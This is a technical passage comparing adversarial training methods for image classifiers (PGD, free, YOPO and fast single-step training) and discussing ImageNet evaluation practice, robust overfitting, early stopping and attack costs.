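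The larger problem with this workaround is that nobody else could check the result. The score would depend on an attack the researcher ran in private, and a weaker attack would produce a better score. The organisers could run the attacks themselves, but they would have to collect the networks and pay for the computation. PGD-50 with ten restarts takes up to 500 forward-backward passes per image, or 50 million for the whole test set. A single submission could therefore require over 40% as many passes as an ordinary training run of 90 epochs.

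Anyone can attack a released network on the validation set and correct the published figure. The validation set is also a fair statistical substitute for the official test set, though it is half the size. Russakovsky and colleagues describe how the organisers split one pool of photographs at random into the two sets, so a network that nobody has tuned on either should have the same expected accuracy on both.

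### Training, choosing settings and measuring

It is harder to ensure that nobody has tuned on the validation set. Training images determine the weights, but researchers also have to choose settings such as the learning rate (the size of each weight update), the number of epochs and the step size of the attack. Accuracy on the training images is a poor guide to these choices, because the network may have memorised those images. The final measurement needs images that influenced neither the weights nor the settings. ImageNet's designers provided a separate set for each purpose. Researchers who use the validation set for the final measurement have no separate images for choosing settings unless they hold some out from the training set.

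Choosing settings on the validation set leaks information about its images into the network, so accuracy reported on the same images tends to be too high. Suppose a researcher trains 20 variants that each have a true robust accuracy of 40%. On 1,000 images, their scores would scatter around 40% with a standard error of 1.5 points, and the best of 20 independent scores would average about 43%, which is 3 points too high by chance alone. On 50,000 images, the excess would be only 0.4 points. The actual effect is smaller in both cases, because variants tested on the same images tend to fail on the same ones.

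The ImageNet server's limit of two submissions a week reduces this kind of selection. In a first notice, ImageNet (2015), the organisers reported that a group had used several accounts to exceed the limit. Two weeks later, in ImageNet (2015), they identified the group as a team from Baidu, which had made at least 200 submissions from at least 30 accounts in under six months, when the rules allowed about 47.

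The organisers explained that the team could have gained by picking the best of many nearly identical networks, which gives "a small but potentially significant advantage", and by using test scores to decide which methods to develop next. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's and asked it not to submit anything for 12 months. The team apologised. With the validation set, no server counts how often researchers check their scores, so only their own discipline limits it.

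Siddiqui and Breuel say they used the validation set as their test set because they had no direct access to the real one, so they tuned no settings on it. Their perturbation limit of 4/255 followed common practice. Earlier groups may well have developed such conventions by looking at the same 50,000 images, so some information about those images could have leaked into the settings. But all the networks Siddiqui and Breuel compared would share the advantage, and absolute accuracy is less important here because they were asking which layers matter.

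Other papers leave more room for doubt. Wang and Zhang evaluated their ImageNet networks on the validation set. They had planned to train with one-step attacks but switched to two steps after one-step training failed badly at 16/255, and they don't say which images they used to judge the failure. A leak here would probably be harmless, because a severe failure would be obvious on any set of images. It would matter more if they had been choosing between two settings that performed almost equally well.

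A held-out set allows researchers to select a model without using the test set. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, held out 1,024 images when training on CIFAR-10. They trained two networks for each setting, used PGD-40 on the held-out images to decide when to stop each one, and chose the better of the two on the same images. They then measured its robust accuracy on the test set with a stronger combination of attacks.

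The same procedure would take little extra compute on ImageNet. Holding out ten images per class removes 10,000 images, or 0.8% of the training set. Attacking them with PGD-10 after each of 90 epochs takes 9 million passes, the equivalent of 7 epochs, compared with 360 for training with PGD-3. The training images come from the original ImageNet collection, while the organisers gathered the validation images separately using the same search and voting procedure, so accuracy may differ a little between held-out and validation images. This matters for choosing settings only if the best setting differs too.

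### Robust overfitting and when to stop

In ordinary training, the choice of when to stop usually matters little, because accuracy on unseen images tends to keep improving and the final weights are about as good as any earlier ones. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust accuracy on unseen images peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting.

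On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues trained a network for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate by a factor of 10 after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut and then declined. They found the same pattern on other datasets. The table compares the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the average of the last five epochs. They report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, so the figures here are converted from theirs.

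| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues started with the robust ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues had released and continued training it with five-step attacks at a constant, low learning rate. Its robust accuracy rose from 33.6% to 37.3% at the best checkpoint, then fell to an average of 14.5% at the end. Whether more training would have seemed helpful or very harmful therefore depended on when they stopped.

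The ImageNet drop is the largest in the table but the hardest to interpret. Robust accuracy over the last five epochs varied with a standard deviation of almost 9 points. Random selection of test images can't explain swings that large, so the network itself must have changed a lot from one epoch to the next. Clean accuracy also fell, from 63.0% at the best checkpoint to an average of 49.5%, whereas on CIFAR-10 it rose slightly while robust accuracy declined, so some other instability may have added to the robust overfitting. The training logs for the released network were missing, so Rice and colleagues didn't know how long or on what schedule it had already been trained. The experiment shows that an ImageNet network can lose much of its robustness through further training, but 23 points is not a reliable estimate of the loss in a normal run.

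The obvious remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. If researchers choose that checkpoint on the validation set and report its accuracy on the same images, they leak information in the way described above. Rice and colleagues tested whether choosing it on a held-out set would work as well. They removed 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest and chose the checkpoint that did best on the held-out images. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set itself.

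The result suggests that choosing a checkpoint on held-out images sacrifices almost no robustness, and that choosing on the test set would have exaggerated robustness very little. However, it comes from one network on CIFAR-10, where 1,000 images provide about 100 for each of the ten classes, compared with one per class on ImageNet. A held-out set of that size would still reveal a fall of 20 points, since the standard error is about 1.5 points, but it would be a poor guide to choosing between checkpoints that differ by half a point. The CIFAR-10 result also doesn't show how well held-out training images predict accuracy on ImageNet's separately collected validation images.

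Even when leakage is small, unequal stopping rules can make a comparison misleading. In 2019, TRADES, a method that balances clean against robust accuracy, appeared to improve substantially on PGD training, with a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues ran its public code and got 55.9% at the best checkpoint but only 49.4% at the end of training. When they gave plain PGD training the same early stopping, architecture and test attack, it reached 57.7%. The apparent advantage of TRADES came from early stopping. Comparing a fast method on a short schedule with a slow method on a long one can mislead in the same way, because the slow method may have peaked long before training ended.

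Single-step training also suffers from robust overfitting. This is distinct from catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses, even on training images. When Rice and colleagues trained with one-step attacks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, robust accuracy peaked at 46.3% and ended at 40.2%. When they trained for only 50 epochs, with a learning rate that first rises and then falls to zero, the final network reached 46.8%, so they did not need to go back to an earlier checkpoint. With too few epochs, the network was less robust, and with too many, robust overfitting returned. Using a short schedule is therefore a form of early stopping, and researchers should choose the number of epochs on held-out images.

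Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies on CIFAR-10, including penalties on large weights and stronger changes to the training images. None did as well at the end of training as early stopping alone. Rebuffi and colleagues later got better results by combining two techniques. They replaced parts of each training image with patches from another, and they evaluated a running average of the weights from training instead of the latest weights. With both techniques, robust accuracy kept rising through the part of training where it had previously declined. Their best network's robust accuracy was almost 3 points higher than the previous best without extra data. They confirmed the benefit on several small datasets, up to Tiny ImageNet, but not on full ImageNet, and they still used early stopping.

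### The cost of attacking 50,000 images

Measuring clean accuracy on the validation set takes 50,000 evaluations of the network, which is trivial compared with training. Measuring robust accuracy takes much more compute. PGD-50 with ten restarts takes up to 50 × 10 × 50,000 = 25 million passes, or about 20 epoch-equivalents, while the 15 epochs of one-step training that Peng and colleagues used to explore designs take 30. A thorough test can therefore use two thirds as much compute as the training it evaluates.

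Evaluators can reduce this computation by dropping each image as soon as an attack succeeds. If robust accuracy is 40% and the first attempt succeeds on nearly all the vulnerable images, the other nine restarts run on only about 20,000 images. The total falls to about 11.5 million passes, or 9 epoch-equivalents.

AutoAttack can take more compute, largely because of Square Attack, which queries the network up to 5,000 times per image. If the other attacks fail on 20,000 images, Square Attack may need up to 100 million evaluations of the network. Each takes about a third as long as a training pass because it needs no gradients, but 100 million of them still take as long as 26 epochs of ordinary training. Researchers therefore have good reason to test on a subset.

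The price of a subset is sampling error. For a robust accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 40% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 points on 1,000 images, 0.7 points on 5,000 and 0.2 points on 50,000. A 95% interval is about two standard errors either way, so a score of 40% on 5,000 images is compatible with a true value between 38.6% and 41.4%. Using 5,000 images is therefore precise enough for most purposes, but not for ranking networks that are half a point apart.

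Comparisons between two networks are more precise if both are tested on the same images. If network A alone withstands the attack on 6% of 5,000 images, and network B alone on 4%, then A is 2 points more robust, with a standard error of 0.45 points. A lead that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If each network had been tested on its own random sample of 5,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point, and the same lead would be barely convincing. The subset also has to be random or balanced across classes. The validation set has 50 images per class, so if the software sorts them by class, the first 5,000 will cover only 100 of the 1,000 classes.

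With limited computation, a strong attack on a subset is usually better than a weak attack on every image. At 16/255, Wang and Zhang's ResNet-152 kept 19.8% accuracy under a non-targeted PGD-10 attack, but only 7.4% under PGD-100. Running PGD-10 on all 50,000 images takes 500,000 passes, the same as running PGD-100 on 5,000. PGD-10 on the full set would overstate robust accuracy by at least 12 points, while PGD-100 on the subset has a standard error of 0.4 points.

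The weaker attack can also distort a comparison. Under PGD-10, Wang and Zhang's network was 2.7 points more accurate than the ResNet-152 by Xie and colleagues, which had 17.1% accuracy. Under PGD-100, the lead shrank to 0.1 points, too small to distinguish the two networks even on the full validation set.

### Reused images and ambiguous labels

Careful practice within one study doesn't prevent leakage across the field. Researchers have published results on the same 50,000 images since 2012, and later groups build on the methods that scored well. Some of those methods may owe part of their success to peculiarities of these images.

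Researchers can check for overfitting to a test set by collecting new images. Rice and colleagues saw no sign that choosing checkpoints on the CIFAR-10 test set had caused significant overfitting to it, and they cite a similar finding by Recht and colleagues for ordinary networks. For ImageNet, researchers can use ImageNetV2, a newer test set that TensorFlow distributes. It has 10,000 images and the same 1,000 classes, so networks trained on ImageNet can run on it without changes. A robust accuracy of 40% measured on it has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points.

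A lower score on new images would not by itself prove that researchers had overfitted to the validation set, since the new images may be harder. A change in the ranking of methods would be stronger evidence. If methods tuned for years on the validation set lost more accuracy than older or less tuned ones, part of their lead probably came from reusing that set. To test robust networks this way, researchers would have to run a new attack on the new images, with the same perturbation limit and number of steps.

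Label errors could also distort the results. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. The validation images went through the same labelling procedure, so their error rate should be similar. At this rate, wrong labels would shift robust accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point at most and affect all networks in much the same way.

But this check counts only one kind of error. The labelling workers only confirmed that the named object was present, however cluttered the scene was. A photograph of a dog on a sofa might be labelled "sofa" when "dog" would be just as accurate. The contest allowed for this by accepting five guesses, but robust accuracy normally depends on the network's first guess. If an attack changes the prediction from "sofa" to the dog's actual breed, the evaluation counts the attack as successful even though the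 new label is also correct. This makes robust accuracy look lower than it would with more complete labels.

Other researchers have since relabelled the validation images. TensorFlow's *imagenet2012_real* pairs them with "re-assessed" labels from the paper *Are we done with ImageNet*. Another collection distributed by TensorFlow allows several correct labels per image and marks some images as problematic, such as those that are computer-rendered or heavily edited. Its documentation advises users to leave these out and to accept a prediction if annotators marked it as correct or unclear.

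When an image has several acceptable labels, rescoring old adversarial images is not enough to measure robustness. An attack on a single label may only move the prediction to another acceptable label, when a different change within the same limit might have produced a wrong answer. Rescoring would count that image as robust and so overstate robust accuracy. A proper test would run the attack again with a loss that covers all the acceptable labels, so that the attack succeeds only if the prediction is outside that list.

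## Free adversarial training: one gradient for the image and the weights

PGD training runs most of its forward-backward passes only to attack the images, although each of those passes could also provide a gradient for the weights. Shafahi and colleagues designed free adversarial training to update both the images and the weights on every pass, so the attack needs no separate passes.

The backward pass in ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of every layer except the first. The first layer's input is the image, so computing that gradient too adds work only in the first layer.

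### The algorithm

The user chooses a perturbation limit ε, a learning rate τ, a number of repeats m and a budget of N epoch-equivalents. Free-m then works as follows:

1. Set the perturbation δ to zero. It has one entry for every colour value of every image in a minibatch.
2. Go through the training set N/m times. For each minibatch, with images x and labels y, do these steps m times:
   - Run one forward-backward pass on the altered images x + δ. This gives a gradient for the weights, g_θ, averaged over the minibatch, and a gradient for the images, g_x.
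   - Update the weights: θ ← θ − τ · g_θ
   - Update the perturbation: δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g_x), −ε, +ε)
3. Between minibatches, leave δ as it is.

The perturbation update is an FGSM step of full size ε. Each forward-backward pass allows only one such step, and a single step is a weak attack, so the method trains on each minibatch m times in a row, which Shafahi and colleagues call minibatch replay. Dividing the number of epochs, N, by m keeps the total number of passes constant.

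Each pass computes both gradients before updating the weights or the image, so a new perturbation affects the weights only at the next repeat. With m = 1, no minibatch would be repeated, and the network would train on each image only with a perturbation computed for another image.

### One minibatch with m = 4

In this example, one colour value is 120, ε = 4/255, and the previous minibatch left a perturbation of +4 at that value's position. The weights start at θ₀. The gradient signs are invented.

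| Repeat | Weights used | Perturbation used | Altered value | Sign of gradient | New perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₀ | +4 | 124 | negative | 0 |
| 2 | θ₁ | 0 | 120 | negative | −4 |
| 3 | θ₂ | −4 | 116 | negative | −4 (clipped from −8) |
| 4 | θ₃ | −4 | 116 | positive | 0 |

The fourth repeat also produces the weights θ₄, and the next minibatch starts with those weights and a perturbation of 0 in this position.

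The first repeat trains the network on a perturbation computed for the previous image. The next three use perturbations that include one, two and three steps computed for the current image. The step computed in the fourth repeat is applied only to the next image.

PGD-3 also takes four passes per minibatch, but it makes three attack steps against fixed weights and then updates the weights once. Free-4 updates the weights four times, so its attack is always slightly out of date. In the fourth repeat, for example, the perturbation consists of steps against θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂, but the network's weights are now θ₃. The weights usually change little from one update to the next, so the mismatch is probably small.

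Full-size steps starting from zero also limit each entry of the perturbation to −ε, 0 or +ε, while PGD with smaller steps can reach values in between.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) questioned the carried-over perturbation, since there is little reason to expect a perturbation computed for one photograph to be a good starting point for another. They suspected that the carried-over perturbation helps mainly because it isn't zero, so they developed fast adversarial training, which starts from a random perturbation.

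### What is free, and what replay costs

The ImageNet runs had a budget of 92 epoch-equivalents, so Free-4, which uses m = 4, goes through the data 92 / 4 = 23 times. At 256 images per minibatch, the training set makes 5,005 minibatches, and Free-4 updates the weights 5,005 × 23 × 4 = 460,460 times. Ordinary training for 92 epochs makes the same number of updates (5,005 × 92), and both take about 118 million forward-backward passes, counting each image separately. Running times were also similar on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training took 780 minutes and free training took 785 to 816, depending on m.

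So the attack adds no computation, but the network now visits each image 23 separate times instead of 92. The four updates in a visit use the same minibatch, so the network learns less from them than it would from four different ones. If the software crops and flips images at random when it loads them, the network also trains on 23 versions of each image instead of 92.

Shafahi and colleagues measured the effect of replay alone by training networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without any attack. Clean accuracy fell slightly for small m and drastically for large m. Even at m = 16, it was higher than that of networks trained with PGD-7, so replay seemed acceptable at the values they needed, which were 10 or less. They also considered the risk of forgetting. If all the informative images of one class happened to come early in a pass through the data, the network would not see them again for most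 of that pass.

*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) raises a related objection, that a classifier may overfit to certain classes if it trains repeatedly on unbalanced data. This could matter more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because a minibatch of 128 CIFAR-10 images has about 13 from each class, while 256 random ImageNet images cover only about 226 of the 1,000 classes. Ordinary training also uses minibatches that lack many classes, but free training takes m consecutive steps on each one.

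Reusing gradients can cause other problems when it is added to a different method. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) describes trying this in a procedure that trains on both clean and adversarial images. Training became unstable, and the loss sometimes stopped being a valid number. The suspected cause was batch normalisation, which rescales a network's features by their average and spread. The attack used long-run averages of these statistics, while the weight updates used values from the current minibatch. Free-m, as Shafahi and colleagues wrote it, avoids this mismatch because both gradients come from the same pass.

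### Results on ImageNet

Shafahi and colleagues trained each ResNet-50 in about 50 hours on four P100s, or about 200 GPU-hours. They used non-targeted attacks for both training and testing. The table gives their results at ε = 2/255. The visit counts are based on an assumed budget of 92 epoch-equivalents for every m, and the last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Training | Visits per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-100 | Robust share of correctly classified images |
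|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-2 | 46 | 71.2% | 36.3% | 51% |
| Free-4 | 23 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 67% |
| Free-6 | about 15 | 60.6% | 41.9% | 69% |
| Free-8 | about 12 | 58.1% | 40.0% | 69% |

Going from two repeats to four made the network much more robust but lowered clean accuracy by 7 points. Beyond four, the last column hardly changes. Robust accuracy falls because the network classifies fewer images correctly before the attack, while the attack breaks about the same share of those it gets right. More repeats no longer help, and they still reduce the number of visits.

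On CIFAR-10, the best setting was m = 8. Wong and colleagues count that run as 205 epoch-equivalents. Dividing by m gives about 26 visits per image, close to the 23 for the best ImageNet setting. The number of visits may matter more than m itself, but two datasets and a few values of m are weak evidence for a rule.

Shafahi and colleagues compared the values of m on the validation images, so their choice of m = 4 used some information from them. This can't matter much, because the lead of 1.5 points over m = 6 is several times the sampling error on 50,000 images. Free-4 also did best at the other perturbation limits they tried, up to 7/255, but robust accuracy fell as the limit grew. The 40% accuracy for ImageNet in the paper's abstract applies only at the smallest of these limits. At 4/255, the Free-4 ResNet-50 had 31.8% robust accuracy.

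A longer attack made little difference to these scores. At 2/255, the Free-4 network had 43.5% accuracy under PGD-10 and 43.4% under PGD-100. To check whether free training only hides the gradient from the attacker, Shafahi and colleagues also plotted the loss around a few CIFAR-10 images for a Free-8 network and one trained with PGD-7. Both surfaces were smooth, and the loss rose fastest in the direction of the attack, as it should if the attacker can rely on the gradient.

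Wong and colleagues repeated the ImageNet training with the released code on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, and each training run took 52 hours. Their Free-4 networks kept 43.3% accuracy at 2/255 and 31.2% at 4/255 under PGD-50, compared with 43.4% and 31.9% in the original. Using ten restarts of the attack lowered the new scores by less than 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky run or on particular hardware, though any mistake in the code would have affected both sets of results.

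### The comparison with PGD-2

The week-long PGD-2 run described earlier used attack steps of 2/255 and otherwise the same settings as free training at ε = 4/255. Shafahi and colleagues also applied Free-4 to two larger networks, which they reported took 1.7 and 2.4 times as long to train as a ResNet-50. The table gives measured times for the ResNet-50s and estimates based on these ratios for the larger networks.

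| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-100 | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Free-4 | 60.2% | 31.8% | 3,016 minutes (50 hours) |
| ResNet-101, Free-4 | 63.3% | 34.3% | about 85 hours |
| ResNet-152, Free-4 | 64.4% | 36.0% | about 121 hours |
| ResNet-50, PGD-2 | 64.1% | 36.3% | 10,435 minutes (174 hours) |

Shafahi and colleagues claim robustness "comparable" to PGD training for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and their results on both datasets support this. On CIFAR-10, Free-8 had 46.3% accuracy under PGD-20 with ten restarts, compared with 45.5% for a published PGD-7 network. Five Free-8 runs varied by only about 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, Free-8 was 3 points more accurate than PGD-7 under PGD-20 and also had higher clean accuracy. On both datasets, free training took about a seventh as long as PGD-7 training.

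On ImageNet, the claim doesn't hold for networks of the same size. PGD-2 is a much weaker training attack than PGD-7, yet it beat Free-4 by 4.5 points of robust accuracy and 3.9 points of clean accuracy. The 4.5-point gap is about 20 times the standard error on 50,000 images and two thirds of the range that Peng and colleagues found among their 20 ResNet-50 variants, though Shafahi and colleagues call the PGD-2 results only "slightly better". The order was reversed on CIFAR-100, where Free-8 beat PGD-2 by almost 9 points.

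Free training compares better on larger networks. The ResNet-152 trained this way roughly matched the ResNet-50 trained with PGD-2 on both measures, and training took about 70% as long. It could be a reasonable choice for someone who just wants a robust classifier and can accept the extra computation needed to run a ResNet-152, but it doesn't help a researcher who is studying the ResNet-50 itself.

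The comparison also leaves out the most important case for judging efficiency, a PGD-2 run with the same amount of computation as Free-4. PGD-2 had about three times as many forward-backward passes as Free-4. Limited to the same 92 epoch-equivalents, it could have run for about 31 epochs. It would then have visited each image more often than Free-4 does, and each weight update would have used two attack steps against the current weights. Such a run might have scored above or below 31.8%. Without it, the experiment shows that more computation produced a more robust network, but not which method makes better use of the same computation.

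### Overfitting and the theory of simultaneous updates

Free training does better on CIFAR than on ImageNet, possibly because it reduces overfitting, which is a bigger problem on small datasets. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, tested this on several small datasets. They trained with PGD for 200 epochs and with Free-m for 200/m runs through the data, so both methods made the same number of weight updates. The table compares robust accuracy on training and test images, at a limit of 4/255 for Tiny ImageNet and 8/255 for the others.

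| Dataset | Training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 95.1% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Free-8 | 55.6% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-10 | 96.0% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Free-8 | 36.7% | 24.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD-10 | 100.0% | 13.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Free-8 | 60.2% | 15.7% |

Networks trained with PGD almost memorised the training images, including the adversarial versions. Networks trained with the free method fitted those images far less well but scored higher on the test images, and their training took one eleventh as many forward-backward passes. On CIFAR-10, they also did better against Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so hidden gradients are unlikely to explain their advantage.

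However, the comparison favors free training because 200 epochs is long enough for robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found that early stopping raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by about 8 points, more than Free-8's 4.5-point lead here. When Wong and colleagues gave both methods shorter schedules on CIFAR-10, PGD-7 reached 50.7% and Free-8 reached 46.2%. Much of free training's success on CIFAR may therefore come from comparing it with PGD networks that trained for too long.

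Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the smaller gap between training and test images, based on algorithmic stability. They compare two training runs on sets of n images that differ in a single image. If that difference can change the final network's worst-case loss on any input by only a small amount on average, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most that amount.

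Suppose that the defender always finds the exact worst perturbation. A tiny difference in weights between the two runs can then move the worst perturbation from one side of the permitted region to the other. Every update can push the runs apart, even on images they share, and having more training images doesn't reduce the effect. In free training, the perturbation moves by gradient steps, so runs with nearly equal weights also have nearly equal perturbations. After T weight updates, the upper bounds on the gap grow in proportion to

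- (T/n)^(a/(a+1)) with exact worst perturbations,
- T^(b/(b+1)) / n with free training,

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the step sizes and the smoothness of the loss. With a fixed number of epochs, T grows in proportion to n. The first bound then stays the same however large the dataset is, while the second shrinks towards zero.

These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for one method doesn't prove that its actual gap is smaller. The proof also concerns a modified algorithm, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, follows the gradient instead of its sign, and draws a new random perturbation for each minibatch instead of carrying over the old one. The last change, at least, had no obvious ill effect in the experiments, which supports Wong and colleagues' doubt that the carried-over perturbation matters.

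Cheng and colleagues credit the smaller gap to updating the images and weights simultaneously. Their explanation builds on *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020), which studies problems where one player minimises a loss while another maximises it. Simultaneous and alternating updates have similar bounds in the simplest class of these problems, but can lead to different gaps in harder ones. The explanation seems doubtful for adversarial training, because Cheng and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for fast adversarial training, which computes the two gradients in separate passes. The better bound may come from taking a few gradient steps instead of finding the exact maximum, whether or not the weights are updated at the same time.

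A different stability analysis, *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, attributes the robust overfitting of PGD training to the sign function in the attack. A tiny change in a gradient near zero can flip its sign, which makes the perturbation jump. The original form of free training also takes full-size sign steps, so this explanation gives no clear reason to expect free training to overfit less.

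Free training may do well on small datasets because it overfits less. This benefit should be smaller on ImageNet, where a network has far more images to memorise, but the disadvantage of replay would remain, because the network still trains on each image on fewer separate occasions. This conjecture is consistent with free training's 4.5-point deficit against PGD-2. Measuring Free-4's robust accuracy on the ImageNet training images would help to test it, since a low score would suggest that the network had learned too little.

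### YOPO: repeating only the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, found another way to save passes at about the same time. Their method, YOPO, relies on the fact that a perturbation affects the loss only through the output of the first layer. Write that output as z = f₀(x + δ). By the chain rule, the gradient for the perturbation is

∇_δ L = (∂z/∂δ)ᵀ · p, with p = ∇_z L

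Computing p takes a pass through the whole network, but the other factor involves only the first layer. YOPO-m-n computes p a total of m times, and after each computation it updates the perturbation n times with p held fixed. YOPO-5-3 therefore makes 15 perturbation updates with five full passes, while PGD-10 makes ten updates with 11 full passes.

Holding p fixed is an approximation, since the true p changes as the image changes. The benefit of the n updates made with p fixed depends on the first layer. If that layer is a plain convolution, which is linear, ∂z/∂δ is constant, so the updates all point the same way and amount to one longer step.

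YOPO also reuses gradients for the weights, adding up the weight gradients from the m full passes and updating the weights once at the end. Zhang and colleagues describe Free-m as essentially YOPO-m-1, except that Free-m updates the weights after every pass. They prefer a single update because of momentum, a common technique that adds a running total of earlier gradients to each update. They warn that overfitting becomes a serious problem if that total builds up over several versions of the same minibatch.

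They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet-34, under PGD-20:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 233 |
| PGD-10 | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| Free-8 | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, YOPO-5-3 was slightly more robust than Free-8 and took about 70% of the time. But Free-8 took almost three times as long as ordinary training, although its design adds no passes. Zhang and colleagues ran Free-8 with Shafahi and colleagues' released code, so differences in software or schedule probably explain part of the extra time. Shafahi and colleagues replied with a run that used the same architecture and minibatch size, in which Free-10 reached 48.03%, compared with 47.98% for YOPO-5-3.

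YOPO-3-5 and YOPO-5-3 both make 15 perturbation updates, but YOPO-3-5, which makes only three full passes, lost 5 points of robust accuracy. Updates computed through only the first layer evidently can't replace full passes one for one. Zhang and colleagues tested YOPO only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their results don't show whether it would avoid the loss of robustness seen with free training on ImageNet.

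## Fast adversarial training: one attack step from a random start

Fast adversarial training drops minibatch replay and attacks each image with a single gradient step, computed for the current weights. Researchers had tried single-step training years earlier but abandoned it because the networks had almost no resistance to iterative attacks. In 2020, Wong and colleagues showed that single-step training can work if the step starts from a random point in the permitted region and isn't too long.

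### Why researchers had dismissed single-step training

The best-known failure is the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks. It withstood those attacks, but against the iterative version at 4/255 it was only two percentage points more accurate than a network with no adversarial training.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how this can happen. Adversarial training calls for the worst permitted perturbation, but single-step training substitutes the output of FGSM or a similar attack, which depends on the network's weights. The network can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by bending the loss surface so sharply around each photograph that the gradient there no longer points towards harmful changes. In the second case, the attack fails and the loss is low, but the network is as vulnerable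 as before.

Their measurements on the same ImageNet network fit the second account. The one-step attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network misclassified 36.3% of adversarial images made on another, undefended network, compared with 26.6% of one-step images made on the network itself. A random step followed by a gradient step raised its error to 64.8%, more than the 58.3% from two gradient steps, so near the original photographs a random first step worked better than one along the gradient.

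### The algorithm

For each minibatch, with images x and labels y, fast adversarial training works as follows:

1. Draw every entry of the perturbation δ at random, uniformly between −ε and +ε.
2. Run a forward-backward pass on x + δ to get the gradient for the images, and take one step: δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, +ε), with α = 1.25ε.
3. Run a second pass on the new x + δ to get the gradient for the weights, and update them.

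These settings have lasted. *SORA* (2026) still gives 10/255 as the recommended step for a limit of 8/255.

Fast training takes two passes per image, compared with one in ordinary or free training. In Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 timings, an epoch-equivalent of free training took 13.1 seconds, an epoch of fast training 25.4 and an epoch of PGD-7 104.9. The last two took 1.9 and 8.0 times as long as free training, close to the 2 and 8 predicted by the K + 1 rule. The abstract's claim that the method is "no more costly than standard training" is therefore wrong for equal numbers of epochs, but about right for total time, because fast training can use a very short schedule. Its ImageNet runs had 15 epochs, or 30 epoch-equivalents, compared with 92 for Free-4.

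### One colour value

For example, suppose a colour value is 120, ε is 4/255, the step is 5/255 and the gradient is positive. If the random start is −3/255, the network first processes a value of 117. The step then moves the perturbation to +2/255, and the network trains on 122. If the start is +1/255, the step would move the perturbation to +6/255, so clipping reduces it to +4/255 and the network trains on 124.

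Any start at or above −1/255 ends on the boundary. These starts cover five-eighths of the range from −4/255 to +4/255, or 62.5% of uniform draws. The other 37.5% end between +1/255 and +4/255. In a cropped ImageNet photograph, about 94,000 of the 150,528 values would end on the boundary.

A full step of 4/255 from a zero start always ends on the boundary. A step of 2ε, or 8/255, also ends there from any random start, because it is large enough to move a perturbation from −4/255 to +4/255.

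### Start and step size on CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues varied the starting perturbation and the step size on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested each network with PGD-50 and ten restarts. The third column follows from the arithmetic above. Its entry for the carried-over perturbation assumes that the new gradient signs are unrelated to the old perturbation.

| Start | Step | Values ending on the boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
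|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | all | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Previous minibatch's perturbation | 8/255 | about 67% | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 50% | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 62.5% | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | all | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The two results with zero robust accuracy are cases of catastrophic overfitting, which cannot be detected from clean accuracy. Stopping training just before the collapse kept robust accuracy at 38.9% with the zero start and 40.4% with the 16/255 step, but clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases.

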